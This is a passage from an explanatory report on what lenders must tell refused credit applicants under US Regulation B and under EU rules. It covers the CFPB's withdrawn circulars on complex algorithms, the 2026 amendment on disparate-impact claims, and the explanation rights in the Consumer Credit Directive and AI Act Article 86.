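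The closest American equivalent to a counterfactual is the counteroffer, in which a lender refuses the requested loan but offers credit on other terms, such as a smaller amount. It describes a change to the loan rather than to the applicant, and the applicant can accept it. Regulation B doesn't require a lender to hold a counteroffer open for any particular time, so a counteroffer gives the applicant less security than the lasting promise that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

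### Withdrawn guidance and an unchanged rule

ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) dealt with the checklist of reasons on the agency's sample forms. In its announcement, the CFPB explained that a broad category is generally not enough. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of their spending behaviour would probably have to give more detail.

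The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew while reviewing its guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy, in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

The circulars explained Regulation B, and their withdrawal did not change the regulation. Compliance Alliance, which advises banks, quotes a passage from it saying that a lender doesn't comply by ticking the closest reason on a form if that was not the reason it used. A lender with an opaque model still has to give accurate reasons, but it no longer has the agency's explicit warning that complexity is no excuse. The European court had adopted that principle less than three months before the withdrawal.

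In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. The amendment, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), leaves the section on notices unchanged but makes the reasons less useful to some people who want to contest a refusal. Regulation B previously allowed claims against a neutral criterion that disproportionately harmed a protected group, such as women or members of a racial minority, unless the lender could justify it. The agency now says the Act does not allow such claims, although the Act still forbids lenders to deliberately use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The law firm Cooley notes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow claims over unintended effects.

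Suppose a notice gives "length of residence" as a reason for refusal, and immigrants are refused more often because of it. The applicant learns the same as before but has fewer ways to use the information.

### Newer rights in Europe

Two further European laws give borrowers a right to an explanation. One, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, applies when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer. The consumer can ask for human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their view and ask for a review. Under the directive's introduction, according to Bauer and colleagues, the explanation should include the main variables. This resembles reason codes more than a counterfactual, although a lender could provide both. EU countries have had to apply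 these rules since 20 November 2026. The rules concern credit, so they probably wouldn't cover an ordinary phone contract like CK's.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of a high-risk AI system. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right can apply when a person makes the final decision with the system's help. Bauer and colleagues see it as a safeguard for cases that other rules might miss.

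The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring. Because Article 86 covers only systems that count as high-risk, refused borrowers probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

### Refused companies

A European company that can't borrow because a model predicts it will fail has none of these rights to an explanation. The GDPR protects people, the directive protects consumers, and the AI Act's high-risk category for credit covers the scoring of people. A sole trader is legally a person, so they may be able to use the GDPR.

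American businesses are better protected, since Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for refusing businesses as well as consumers. For larger businesses and credit from suppliers, the lender may announce its decision orally within a reasonable time, and must give written reasons only if the business asks. The reasons need not include target values, so a refused firm might read "ratio of debts to assets" without learning that 60% would have been enough, or that it can't lower this ratio without changing several others.

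### What lenders send

There is little public evidence on whether lenders send counterfactual explanations. The documented explanations are mostly reason codes in the United States and general statements, such as "equal weighting" in CK's case. The CFPB's second circular suggests that the agency expected some lenders using complex models to rely on the sample checklist, but it doesn't show how many did.

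Companies also publish general information about their scores. Lui and colleagues report that FICO gives 35% of the weight to repayment history, 30% to amounts owed, 15% to the length of the credit history, and 10% each to new credit and the mix of credit. From these weights, someone with a low score can learn which areas matter for most people, but not which one lowered their own score or how much debt they would have to repay to raise it.

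Borrowers seem to want more. Lui and colleagues surveyed British bank employees and members of the public and found support for a right to be told why an application was refused, along with the criteria and weightings. The surveys did not test which explanation would help people.

Regulators could find out what lenders tell refused applicants without running a new experiment. Regulation B requires American lenders to keep records of applications, so an agency could sample refusal notices, compare the stated reasons with the model's scores, and count how many notices gave the applicant a target to reach.
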